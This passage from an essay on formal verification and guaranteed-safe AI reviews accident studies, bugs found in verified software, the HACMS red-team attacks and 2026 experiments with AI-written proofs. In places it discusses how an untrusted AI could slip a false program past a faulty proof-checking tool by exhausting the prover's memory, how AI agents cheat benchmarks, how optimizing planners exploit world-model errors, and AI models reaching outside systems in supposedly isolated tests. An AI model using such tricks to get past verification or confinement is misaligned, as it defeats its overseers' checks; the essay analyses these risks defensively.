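According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of step 7. The industry's methods are elementary, slow and expensive, but it knows how to use them. People review the code, run tests, and use tools that search the code for errors without running it. They use very little formal verification. Bloomfield and Rushby say that every modern aircraft failure has been attributed to step 5, which may in turn involve mistakes in steps 1 to 4 and in the organisations responsible.

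Bloomfield and Rushby cite only the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in support, but a NASA dataset allows a partial check. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly, more than half of them involving spacecraft. She coded none of the aircraft incidents as a traditional programming error, which supports Bloomfield and Rushby. However, one of those incidents, the 2015 crash of an Airbus A400M on a test flight, fits their statement badly. Four people died because software parameters were missing after installation, and the requirements for the aircraft may have been sound.

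The 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case egregious because the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Prokop coded the same crashes as an "unknown-unknown", her term for something a project could not reasonably have known beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby are more convincing, since sensors fail often enough that step 1 requires their failure rates. Even a valid proof that the MCAS code met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

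### Spacecraft and factories

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She focused on the errors that could have had serious or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely.

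In about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a function incorrectly. In others, it left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, used a wrong value for a condition or limit, or interacted wrongly with another component. Lutz traced most of these faults to developers who had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those cases. The faulty interactions, however, came mostly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams.

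This is weaker evidence against proof than it seems. If a programmer misunderstands a correctly written requirement, for example by thinking the tank's heater should switch off at 47, an attempt to prove that the program meets the requirement will fail. Verification misses the error only when the requirement itself is missing or wrong. Lutz recommended adding formal specifications to the ordinary written ones and searching for hazards early. She also wanted models that predict the range of *possible* values rather than allowable ones, which is close to asking for a sound overapproximation.

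Testers caught her 209 errors before the software went into use, so none of them caused an accident. But testing doesn't find every missing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski say in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for spacecraft and similar systems after deployment. A safety specification for an AI would probably need revision too, so its designers should plan for that from the start.

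The other study, *Out of control* (2003), does cover incidents in service. This booklet from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains why industrial control systems fail and assigns a primary cause to each of 34 incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage for each cause, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

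| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specifications caused three times as many incidents as design and implementation did. But the sample is only 34 incidents, so even if HSE had chosen them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of specification failures would run from about 29% to 61%. HSE probably didn't choose them at random, because it wanted case studies that would show how people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis dates from 1995, although HSE considers its lessons still valid.

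The seven incidents that followed later changes are also relevant to proofs, because a proof covers the plant as it was when somebody modelled it. If a technician fits a more powerful heater to the tank a year later, the assumption about heating becomes false, even though nobody has changed the software.

### How much risk would a proof remove?

Critics have used Mars missions to estimate how much total risk a proof about software can remove. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied a formal tool called PropCheck to the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land in 2021. PropCheck explores every state a design can reach, and it ruled out design errors for every permitted input. The analysis did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer.

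About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

Proofs about code might achieve even less, because some of the software failures were not coding errors. Prokop's list includes two spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter failed because of a mix-up of metric and imperial units, which she classes as an error in the data. Mars Polar Lander switched off its engine too early because the software wrongly treated a signal as a sign of landing. A program can meet its specification and still fail in either way.

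The argument fairly describes what engineers verify today, but it is weaker against guaranteed-safe AI, whose supporters want to model the landing as well as the computer. A verifier could have found the Polar Lander's fault before launch if such a model had included the misleading signal, but somebody would have had to think of including it.

Proofs can also catch some failures that investigators blame on missing requirements. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost their navigation and communication systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop counts this as missing code, a category that covers 40% of her incidents and includes missing requirements. She doubts anybody would have written a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the error.

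But the engineers could have required that the software never crash, whatever position it receives, without thinking of the date line. An attempt to prove that property would have failed, and they could have traced the failed proof to the fault. Engineers can write such a requirement with almost no world model, but it would help with only a minority of failures. In 47 of Prokop's 55 incidents, the software kept running and produced the wrong output, which a verifier can detect only if somebody has specified the right output.

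### Why the shares can mislead

None of these studies measures how often formally proved systems fail. Developers checked most of the systems only with tests and reviews, so the records show what went wrong under those methods. Defects that researchers have found in proved software are more direct evidence.

It is also hard to say what "the cause" of an accident was. Under Lutz's method, a single error can be a program fault at the first "why?", a misunderstanding at the second and bad communication at the third. Prokop remarks that in all her cases one could argue that the software did exactly what its programmers told it to do. An investigator who takes that view can describe nearly any software failure as a requirements failure. Prokop admits that several of her categories are subjective, and she applied them in hindsight, when it is easy to see which piece of code was missing. Some investigators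 didn't look far enough to assign a cause. Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, found that several reports on spacecraft accidents blamed the software without investigating how it was developed.

Even with perfect investigations, a kind of failure may be rare because people work hard to prevent it. Suppose a new aircraft design starts with 90 coding errors and 10 requirements errors, any of which could cause a crash. Reviewers and testers remove all 90 coding errors and 8 of the requirements errors. Every crash after that will come from requirements, although coding errors were originally nine times as common. If a manager cancelled code reviews because of this accident record, coding errors would soon cause crashes too.

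Accident records also leave out successes. Aviation standards require the worst failures to be so unlikely that engineers expect none in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Modern airliners crash so rarely that requirements validation must usually work very well, even if it is the step that fails when accidents do happen. This is some evidence that people can specify safety well enough, at least in a field with a stable environment, trained operators and a long history. But aviation learned many of its requirements from crashes, and nobody can plan to learn that way from an AI accident that people might not recover from.

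The comparison with aircraft may also understate what verification could do for AI. Engineers can check aircraft software reliably because they understand how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour, so for AI they consider steps 6 and 7 difficult as well. Better verification could therefore help AI more than it would help aircraft software, which engineers can already check reliably.

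### Bridges

Dalrymple and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from engineering history. They report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. To achieve this, bridge builders needed models good enough to calculate with and margins for what the models missed, but they did not need certainty.

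The two figures don't show how much of this impressive improvement came from theory. Builders also gained better steel, stricter codes and regular inspections, and they learned from many collapses. Even a mature theory protects people only against the effects they think to calculate. In 1998 an unanticipated oscillation in the control system led to the loss of a Delta III rocket. In 2001 a Pegasus rocket carrying NASA's X-43A aircraft broke up because its designers' analytical models were inaccurate. Prokop's dataset lists both failures as unknown-unknowns, and both happened decades after engineers had worked out the basic theory of rocket flight.

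Dalrymple and colleagues also admire how other safety-critical industries handle assumptions. Developers there must state every premise behind their claim that a risk is acceptably low, and regulators can challenge any premise. This model is sensible to copy, and it is much closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's position than the dispute over the eight steps suggests.

### Adding the missing steps

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows its supporters to add the other steps, and the proposal already includes parts of them. Public deliberation about acceptable risk, challenges from regulators and AI-generated criticism of specifications would all help validate the requirements. But validation in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense means checking the requirements against a list of hazards, and the proposal doesn't say who should draw up that list.

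A verifier can do part of the hazard analysis by searching the world model for sequences of events that end in harm. If the model of an aircraft allows its sensor to give false readings, the search can find a crash like those of the 737 MAX. But, as with the tank's jammed sensor, it cannot find anything the model rules out. So people have to do some of the analysis before they settle the model, preferably without relying on its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby think this takes human skill and experience and is even harder than writing good safety requirements.

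Nuclear engineers agree on a set of worst-case events that a plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might hit the reactor building. Modellers of an AI's environment could do the same, which would give them a reason for including some events and leaving out others. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a list with adequate coverage may be hard to produce for AI. An AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways, whereas a tsunami varies mainly in size.

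The assurance case would be the easiest addition, and probably the most useful. It states how safe the system is and how confident people should be in that assessment. For example, engineers might claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, which means they expect to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty. Guaranteed-safe AI is designed to supply the failure rate. In the bound e + d, the verifier provides e, and the assurance case would have to include an argument that d is small. If the 5% doubt is about the proof's assumptions, it matters far more than the one-in-a-billion failure rate.

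In Bloomfield and Rushby's version of an assurance case, a reviewer can also attach a specific doubt, called a *defeater*, to any part of the argument. "The sensor might jam" would be a defeater for the tank. Before anyone approves the system, its developers have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This prevents people from quietly dropping a doubt once somebody has raised it, though it doesn't ensure that anybody will think of the jammed sensor.

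These additions would take time and money. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that verifying each new AI will become inexpensive once good specifications and scalable tools exist, but aviation practice suggests a limit to those savings. The American regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, because the hazards depend on what the software does in a particular aircraft. A specification written for one use of an AI would likewise need a new hazard analysis before anyone relied on it for another.

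That is manageable for a power grid or a chemical plant, where the engineers know the equipment and its surroundings. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because its developers don't know where other people will use it and so cannot complete even step 1. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this obstacle and recommend working through the process in detail for some representative applications, with particular attention to hazard analysis and to writing and validating the safety requirements.

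## Bug hunts and attacks on verified software

Two research teams have looked for faults in software that came with a machine-checked proof. One team ran it on random inputs, and the other spent months reading and testing its code. Both found faults, but only outside the parts that the proofs covered.

### Where the faults were

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. If the compiler makes a mistake, a correct program can misbehave, and reading the program won't reveal why. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program should.

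In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the rest was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly.

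CompCert also had bugs, but in particular parts of the system. Six of the silent mistranslations came from unproved code in the front end, the first stage of the compiler. One of them made translated programs treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not fit the processor's format. The next tool in the chain rejected such instructions, as the developers had assumed it would.

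The middle stages of a compiler rearrange a program to make it run faster, and CompCert's proof covers them. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every other compiler they tested. They found none in CompCert, although they had designed Csmith to search there and spent about six CPU-years trying. CompCert's main developer also extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could not find any mistranslations in the version under development.

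This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the tests covered only part of the language. A compiler is also an unusually good subject for a proof. Its job is to preserve the meaning of a program, which the C standard already describes in detail, and few AI systems have a comparable requirement.

Distributed systems are harder to specify. Several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them in agreement, even if messages get lost or machines crash. They do this by following a set of rules called a protocol, which programmers often get wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They searched for more than eight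 months, looking for protocol bugs in particular, and found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol.

| Where the fault was | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| The proved part | 0 | 0 |
| Unproved code around it | 6 | 11 |
| The specification or the model | 2 | 2 |
| The tools that run the proof check | Not tested | 3 |

The table leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not assign to any part.

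Most of the 11 bugs in the surrounding code came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the size of the data. Verdi's programmers assumed that the operating system would hand over a client's whole request at once, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that can lose or duplicate messages. The proofs were valid, but the assumptions about the world, W in the Zave–Jackson formula, were false.

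All 16 faults lay in small pieces of the trusted base, typically a few hundred lines of code, where verified software met something else. But Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on those pieces and excluded the operating system and hardware, so their study doesn't show that the rest of the trusted base was sound.

The two specification faults did not make any system misbehave, but they would have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed. In a banking system, such a program might charge a customer twice for one payment. IronFleet's developers answered that exactly-once execution was not part of the property they had set out to prove, so the two groups of experts disagreed about whether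 the specification, though precise, was missing anything.

Fonseca and colleagues turned this trick into a general test of specifications. Their tool damages a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program passes, the specification does not require the behavior that was removed. On three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement. This is one of the few ways to check a specification mechanically, but it can reveal only requirements that the code already meets and the specification omits. If the programmers had not written code to handle duplicate requests, the tool could not have revealed that the specification omitted them.

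The tool faults are the most worrying for guaranteed-safe AI. IronFleet's build tool reported that a program had passed whenever the prover crashed, which could happen just by running out of memory, even if the program asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues remark that the correctness of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. Tegmark and Omohundro have to plan for an adversary because they want to let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof. Such an AI could probably have got any program past IronFleet's tool by making the prover run out of memory.

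A short proof checker, such as the 300-line one that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, would not have prevented this, because the core of the prover was sound and the fault was in a separate program that misread the prover's output. The remedy is to treat everything except an explicit success as a failure, which is easy once somebody has noticed the problem. People who let AI write proofs already take precautions of this kind. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by one of the benchmark's authors, describes a test of AI-written proofs whose software guards against cheating by the AI agents.

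For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year by users and developers of four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because these systems have far more features and users than the verified prototypes. The sample still suggests that proofs prevent a kind of bug that experienced teams keep making. But protocol bugs were only about 2% of the sample, and some 70% were in data storage and management tools, which a proof of the protocol would not have covered.

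### A proved protocol in an unproved program

The prototypes had proofs about the code itself. Companies more often take a protocol that somebody else has proved correct and implement it by hand. The most popular such protocol is Raft, which has a machine-checked proof. Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) reports that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation it tried. Antithesis sells the platform that found them, so it has an interest in the result, but the article explains in detail how the bugs in one implementation, HashiCorp Raft, arise.

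In Raft, the computers elect a leader for each numbered term. The leader decides what goes into the shared record and labels each entry with the term's number. Raft's designers assumed that a computer finishes handling one message before starting the next. HashiCorp's programmers made an exception for heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still running. Their program handles these separately, presumably to save time.

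The most serious bug can then unfold as follows:

1. Computer A is the leader for term 7. Because of a network fault, it has not heard that the others have elected B for term 8.
2. A receives a request from a client and starts to prepare a new entry.
3. Before A has labelled the entry, a heartbeat from B arrives and changes A's term number to 8.
4. A labels its entry "term 8" and sends it out as if it were the leader for that term.
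5. Some computers store A's entry, and others store a different entry from B in the same place with the same label.

The copies now disagree, which Raft is designed to prevent. In one test run with three computers, the copies matched for 243 entries and differed at the 244th. The theorem about Raft remains true, but the program did something that the model did not allow, so the model was not a sound overapproximation of the program.

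Such gaps are common. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found them in several major projects. They arise mainly because engineers optimise their code heavily and rarely add the optimisations to the model. In ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, several concurrent operations carry out what the protocol treats as a single action. A specification can also omit whole features. Raft's formal specification doesn't cover how to bring a computer up to date with a snapshot of the data, and another of HashiCorp's bugs was in the snapshot code.

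Antithesis went on to verify the Raft designs that programmers had implemented. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used AI to derive models from two Raft programs, HashiCorp's and one from the etcd database project. They then alternated between searching the models for violations, testing the programs and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, and the engineers repaired these until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the model. The proofs establish Raft's main safety properties for the repaired designs, but only for the features in the models. The evidence that each program follows its model still comes from tests.

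A company can continue such tests after release. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, describes a tool at the software company Datadog that compares the behaviour of live systems with their formal specifications. It found a subtle bug that ordinary testing had missed. The tool is effectively a runtime monitor, and it checks the assumption that failed in HashiCorp's program.

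### Attacks on aircraft

From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, and DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the results. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the red team had no physical access but received the design documents and all the source code, and had six weeks for each of the main attempts.

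Before the rebuilding, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed the legitimate operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) add in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into a full-sized Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, within an hour.

The rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new code. Its developers proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without valid credentials and that attackers could not exploit memory errors. After six weeks the red team had not broken in.

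For the next, harder test, the developers installed seL4, the kernel with proofs down to the machine code, to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held the critical software, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, and an unverified camera program. The red team received full administrator rights in the Linux compartment. During a flight, it launched an attack from there and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In six weeks, the red team never got out of the Linux compartment.

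This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the idea behind the gatekeeper. A hostile program ran inside the machine, and a formally verified barrier confined it without the defenders trying to understand or reform it. According to Air Force Magazine, DARPA later invited anyone to hack the quadcopter at the 2021 DEF CON security conference, and nobody succeeded.

The before-and-after comparison somewhat overstates what the proofs contributed, because the developers changed much else at the same time. The original quadcopter had practically no security, so adding encryption and credentials would have helped even without proofs. The developers also wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out common memory errors. The compartment test is better evidence of the proofs' effect, since its result depended on the isolation that seL4's proofs guarantee. But the red team did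 not attack the same aircraft running an unverified kernel, so nobody knows how much worse it would have done.

The rules also left out a good deal. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct. Cofer and colleagues required no protection against radio jamming or an attacker who had taken over an authorised user's identity. They reasoned that the aircraft must obey any command from an authorised user, because a military user may legitimately order it to crash. They left an unverified commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer because the other computer, which ran seL4, shielded it from the outside world.

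Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the group that led the red team, credits the developers with an unprecedented level of security against many kinds of attack, but also lists weaknesses that remained at the end. The red team found a way to violate an aircraft's *geofence*, the software that keeps it inside a permitted area. It could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down was poor. Communications had weaknesses too, because the programme had mostly excluded them. People who were not experts in the tools sometimes believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide.

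Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory's account probably differs because the laboratory also counted specifications that did not match what people wanted. The attackers had stopped finding memory errors and holes in the isolation, and found mistakes in specifications and models instead. The poor braking model is the same kind of mistake as assuming that the tank warms by at most 2 degrees per step.

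An attack on Wi-Fi in the same year damaged confidence in proofs much more widely. When a device joins a network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read traffic anyway. The router resends its third message if it gets no reply, so an attacker who blocks the reply can make the device receive that message twice. Many devices then installed the same key again and reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. Once the values repeat, an eavesdropper can decrypt some of the traffic. The theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key. The proof's model did not include key installation, so it could not require that a device install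 each key only once.

### When something searches for the errors

Fisher and colleagues note that makers of safety-critical software have traditionally planned for random, independent failures. Security engineers have to plan for an informed adversary who can trigger a system's failure modes. An AI that optimises its plans can be as dangerous as such an adversary, even if nobody built it to attack.

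This is the problem noted earlier with the bound e + d. If the world model understates the risk of 10 plans in 1,000, a planner that chooses at random will pick one of them 1% of the time, but a planner that ranks those 10 highest will always pick one. The model's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the planner's safety.

This matters even if the planner doesn't examine every plan. If it picks the best-looking of 10 plans drawn at random, it ends up with a flawed plan about 10% of the time. The figure rises to about 65% with 100 plans and 99.9% with 500. A more capable planner considers more options, so the same world model gives less protection against it.

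An AI with no hostile aims and no knowledge of the error can cause harm by trusting the model. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 plans have a true risk of 0.1%, which the model estimates correctly. The other 10 have a true risk of 50%, but the model estimates it at 0.01%. A plan chosen at random causes harm about 0.6% of the time. An AI that picks the plan the model rates safest causes harm half the time.

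The argument depends on some connection between the model's errors and the planner's preferences. If the 10 flawed plans look no better than the others, a planner picks one about 1% of the time, however many it considers. Designers can weaken the connection on purpose. If all 10 are among the 100 best-looking plans and the AI has to choose at random from those 100, it picks a flawed one 10% of the time instead of always, but it also usually passes over the best plan.

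Evidence from random trials does not transfer easily to an AI that chooses its inputs deliberately. Csmith ran for six CPU-years without finding a mistranslation, which is reassuring about programs like the ones it generates, but an AI trying to cause a mistranslation could search for stranger programs. The HACMS attacks are a better guide because the red team chose its inputs. Even those attacks may be a low estimate of the danger, since a capable AI could search for much longer than six weeks and try many more ideas.

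In 2026, Anthropic's AI models reached real outside systems during security tests that were wrongly assumed to be isolated from the internet. The tests involved no formal proof, but a proof that assumed isolation would not have applied to them.

Engineers can use the same kind of search to find errors first. The developers of etcd say their older random tests found bugs only by luck, and that those bugs were hard to reproduce. They now also use Antithesis's platform, which searches for sequences of events that break each safety property. An AI could search a world model in this way before anyone relied on it. But a search inside a simulation finds only the errors that the simulation can show. If the designers of the radar station at Thule had searched a simulated sky without a moon, they would not have found that the rising moon could trigger a false alarm.

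Omohundro starts from the same premise but concludes that strong adversaries make proof more necessary, because a powerful AI is likely to find whatever weaknesses an unproved system has.

How much a proof helps depends on the strength of the attacker. Suppose a system has 100 faults that a proof would remove and 5 in its assumptions, and an attacker needs only one. If the attacker has a 2% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, the chance of a successful attack is about 88% without the proof and 10% with it. A large improvement like this is roughly what happened in HACMS. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each fault, success is practically certain without the proof and still 97% likely with it.

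Omohundro is therefore right that proof is necessary against a very strong attacker, but proof does little good unless the assumptions also improve. He accepts part of this, saying that a proof about software is enough only if attackers are confined to the digital channels the designers intended. He wants a model of the physical device for attackers who can also attack the hardware, and a proof that covers a wider class of attackers than engineers consider today.

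## Experiments in which AI writes the specifications and the proofs

Human experts wrote the specifications and models for CompCert, IronFleet and the HACMS aircraft, and still left gaps. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope that AI will make proofs and world models practical for much larger systems. Dickson predicted in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that AI would help with proofs well before it could help with models and specifications. Several projects from 2026 tested both ideas, at least for software.

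### Cheap proofs

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of how well AI can write proofs, as distinct from specifications, because mathematicians already agree on the statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2. In 2024, mathematicians began a joint effort to write a proof of it that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

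Proofs about software used to take years of expert work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's authorisation engine took four person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a joint project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

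The specifications for the 123 libraries came from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library and should not crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned this expectation into a formal property of the compiled program, which must exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. An assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code, such as that a length is never negative, so a library with more assertions gets a stronger guarantee. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them.

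The world model for these proofs describes a computer: a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. It assumes the program runs as a single thread. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), lists the remaining risks as multiple threads, code that a program loads while it runs, and misbehaving hardware. It reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

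The project is also an unusually direct comparison of proof with testing, because both were used to look for the same kind of failure. Claude found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The 239 programs are only the successes, and Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe.

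More demanding properties need more specification. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal, including a proof that its opening handshake keeps the encryption keys secret. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. This is essentially the gatekeeper design applied to code proofs. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are more than twice the length of seL4's verified C code.

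### A program that never crashes

A no-crash property doesn't depend on what the program is for, so it leaves out most of what people want from it. A tank controller that switches off at a reading of 60 instead of 46 may never crash, but it will overheat the tank. Mistakes like this are *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

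*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 78,000-line collection of security software, most of which AI agents wrote and verified under Philipp's supervision. The proofs consisted of 49,280 separate claims, called proof obligations, all of which passed. One component was FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on an encryption key that should resist quantum computers. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on it, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job.

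FrodoKEM encodes a message in a grid of 64 numbers. The smallest version has a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages, so each number has to carry three or four bits. The agent's encoding routine always used two, so it could not encode the longer messages correctly.

The proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list or using a value before setting it. A routine can pack too few bits without causing any of these errors, so every proof obligation passed. The agent's code also passed the official tests for the smallest version, which compare its output with known correct answers. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the packing error.

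Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Incomplete" would be more accurate than "wrong", because no formal specification defined the correct encoding. But a fuller specification might not have helped. If the agent believed that every number carries two bits, it could have written that belief into the specification too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

Catching this kind of mistake requires testing against something the agent did not write. In the same project, an agent wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each end computes its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. All the proofs passed, and the opening handshake appeared to work because it didn't depend on that order. But when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted packet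 failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and been able to decrypt each other's packets.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When verification took years, readers could assume that researchers had chosen a meaningful property, because their reputations depended on it. Other experts also reviewed the work and built on it, and they still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is far more than experts can review. Even if those numbers are wrong, a reader who sees the word "verified" on a FrodoKEM library could easily assume that it encodes messages correctly.

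Keles is optimistic about formal verification and approves of proofs about compiled programs because they remove the need to trust the compiler. These proofs still rely on descriptions of the processor and of Linux, which somebody has to validate. Somebody also has to choose which property to prove. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that people need to have a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+, a popular language for describing system designs, cannot express some properties.

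### Five hundred real coding issues

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the most careful measurement available supports it.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 problems that users had reported in real Python projects. The reports are in ordinary English and often vague. Programmers had already fixed each problem, so a reference answer existed. One user of a plotting library reported that part of a histogram was cut off. The formal specification for this problem requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point of the drawing, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would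 pass.

The researchers used AI to build a specification like this for every problem, and put each one through a series of checks:

1. An AI agent writes the specification. It can see the report, the faulty code, the programmer's fix and the tests.
2. The agent translates the fixed code and the faulty code into a language that a verifier can handle. The fixed version has to pass verification, and the faulty one has to fail.
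3. For each existing function that the fix calls, an agent writes an *axiom*, a short statement of what the function does. The axiom may be an overapproximation. A program searches for inputs that violate it.
4. The pipeline makes small changes to the correct code. Most of the altered versions have to fail verification.
5. Other AI agents attack the specification by looking for wrong code that passes or correct code that fails.

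A counterexample at any stage sends the work back for revision. Step 4, which makes small changes, resembles the method Fonseca and colleagues used on IronFleet. That method cannot reveal a requirement that the code never met, but the attackers in step 5 can also make comparisons with the English report.

Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 problems to Claude Opus 4.8 without the answers. They tried several setups and counted a problem as solved if the agent's fix passed tests the agent had not seen. The results below for formal specifications are averages over three verifiers.

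| What the agent received or had to do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the report and the code | 85.0% |
| Also had to write its own specification and verify its code against it | 84.8% |
| Received the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| Received a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification cut the failures from 15% to about 5%, and knowing where to make the change accounts for only a third of that improvement. But an agent that wrote its own specification gained nothing. This is good evidence for De Millo and colleagues' warning that a specification is useful only if it has a different origin from the program. If an agent misunderstands the report, it makes the same mistake in both the code and the specification, and the proof shows only that the two agree.

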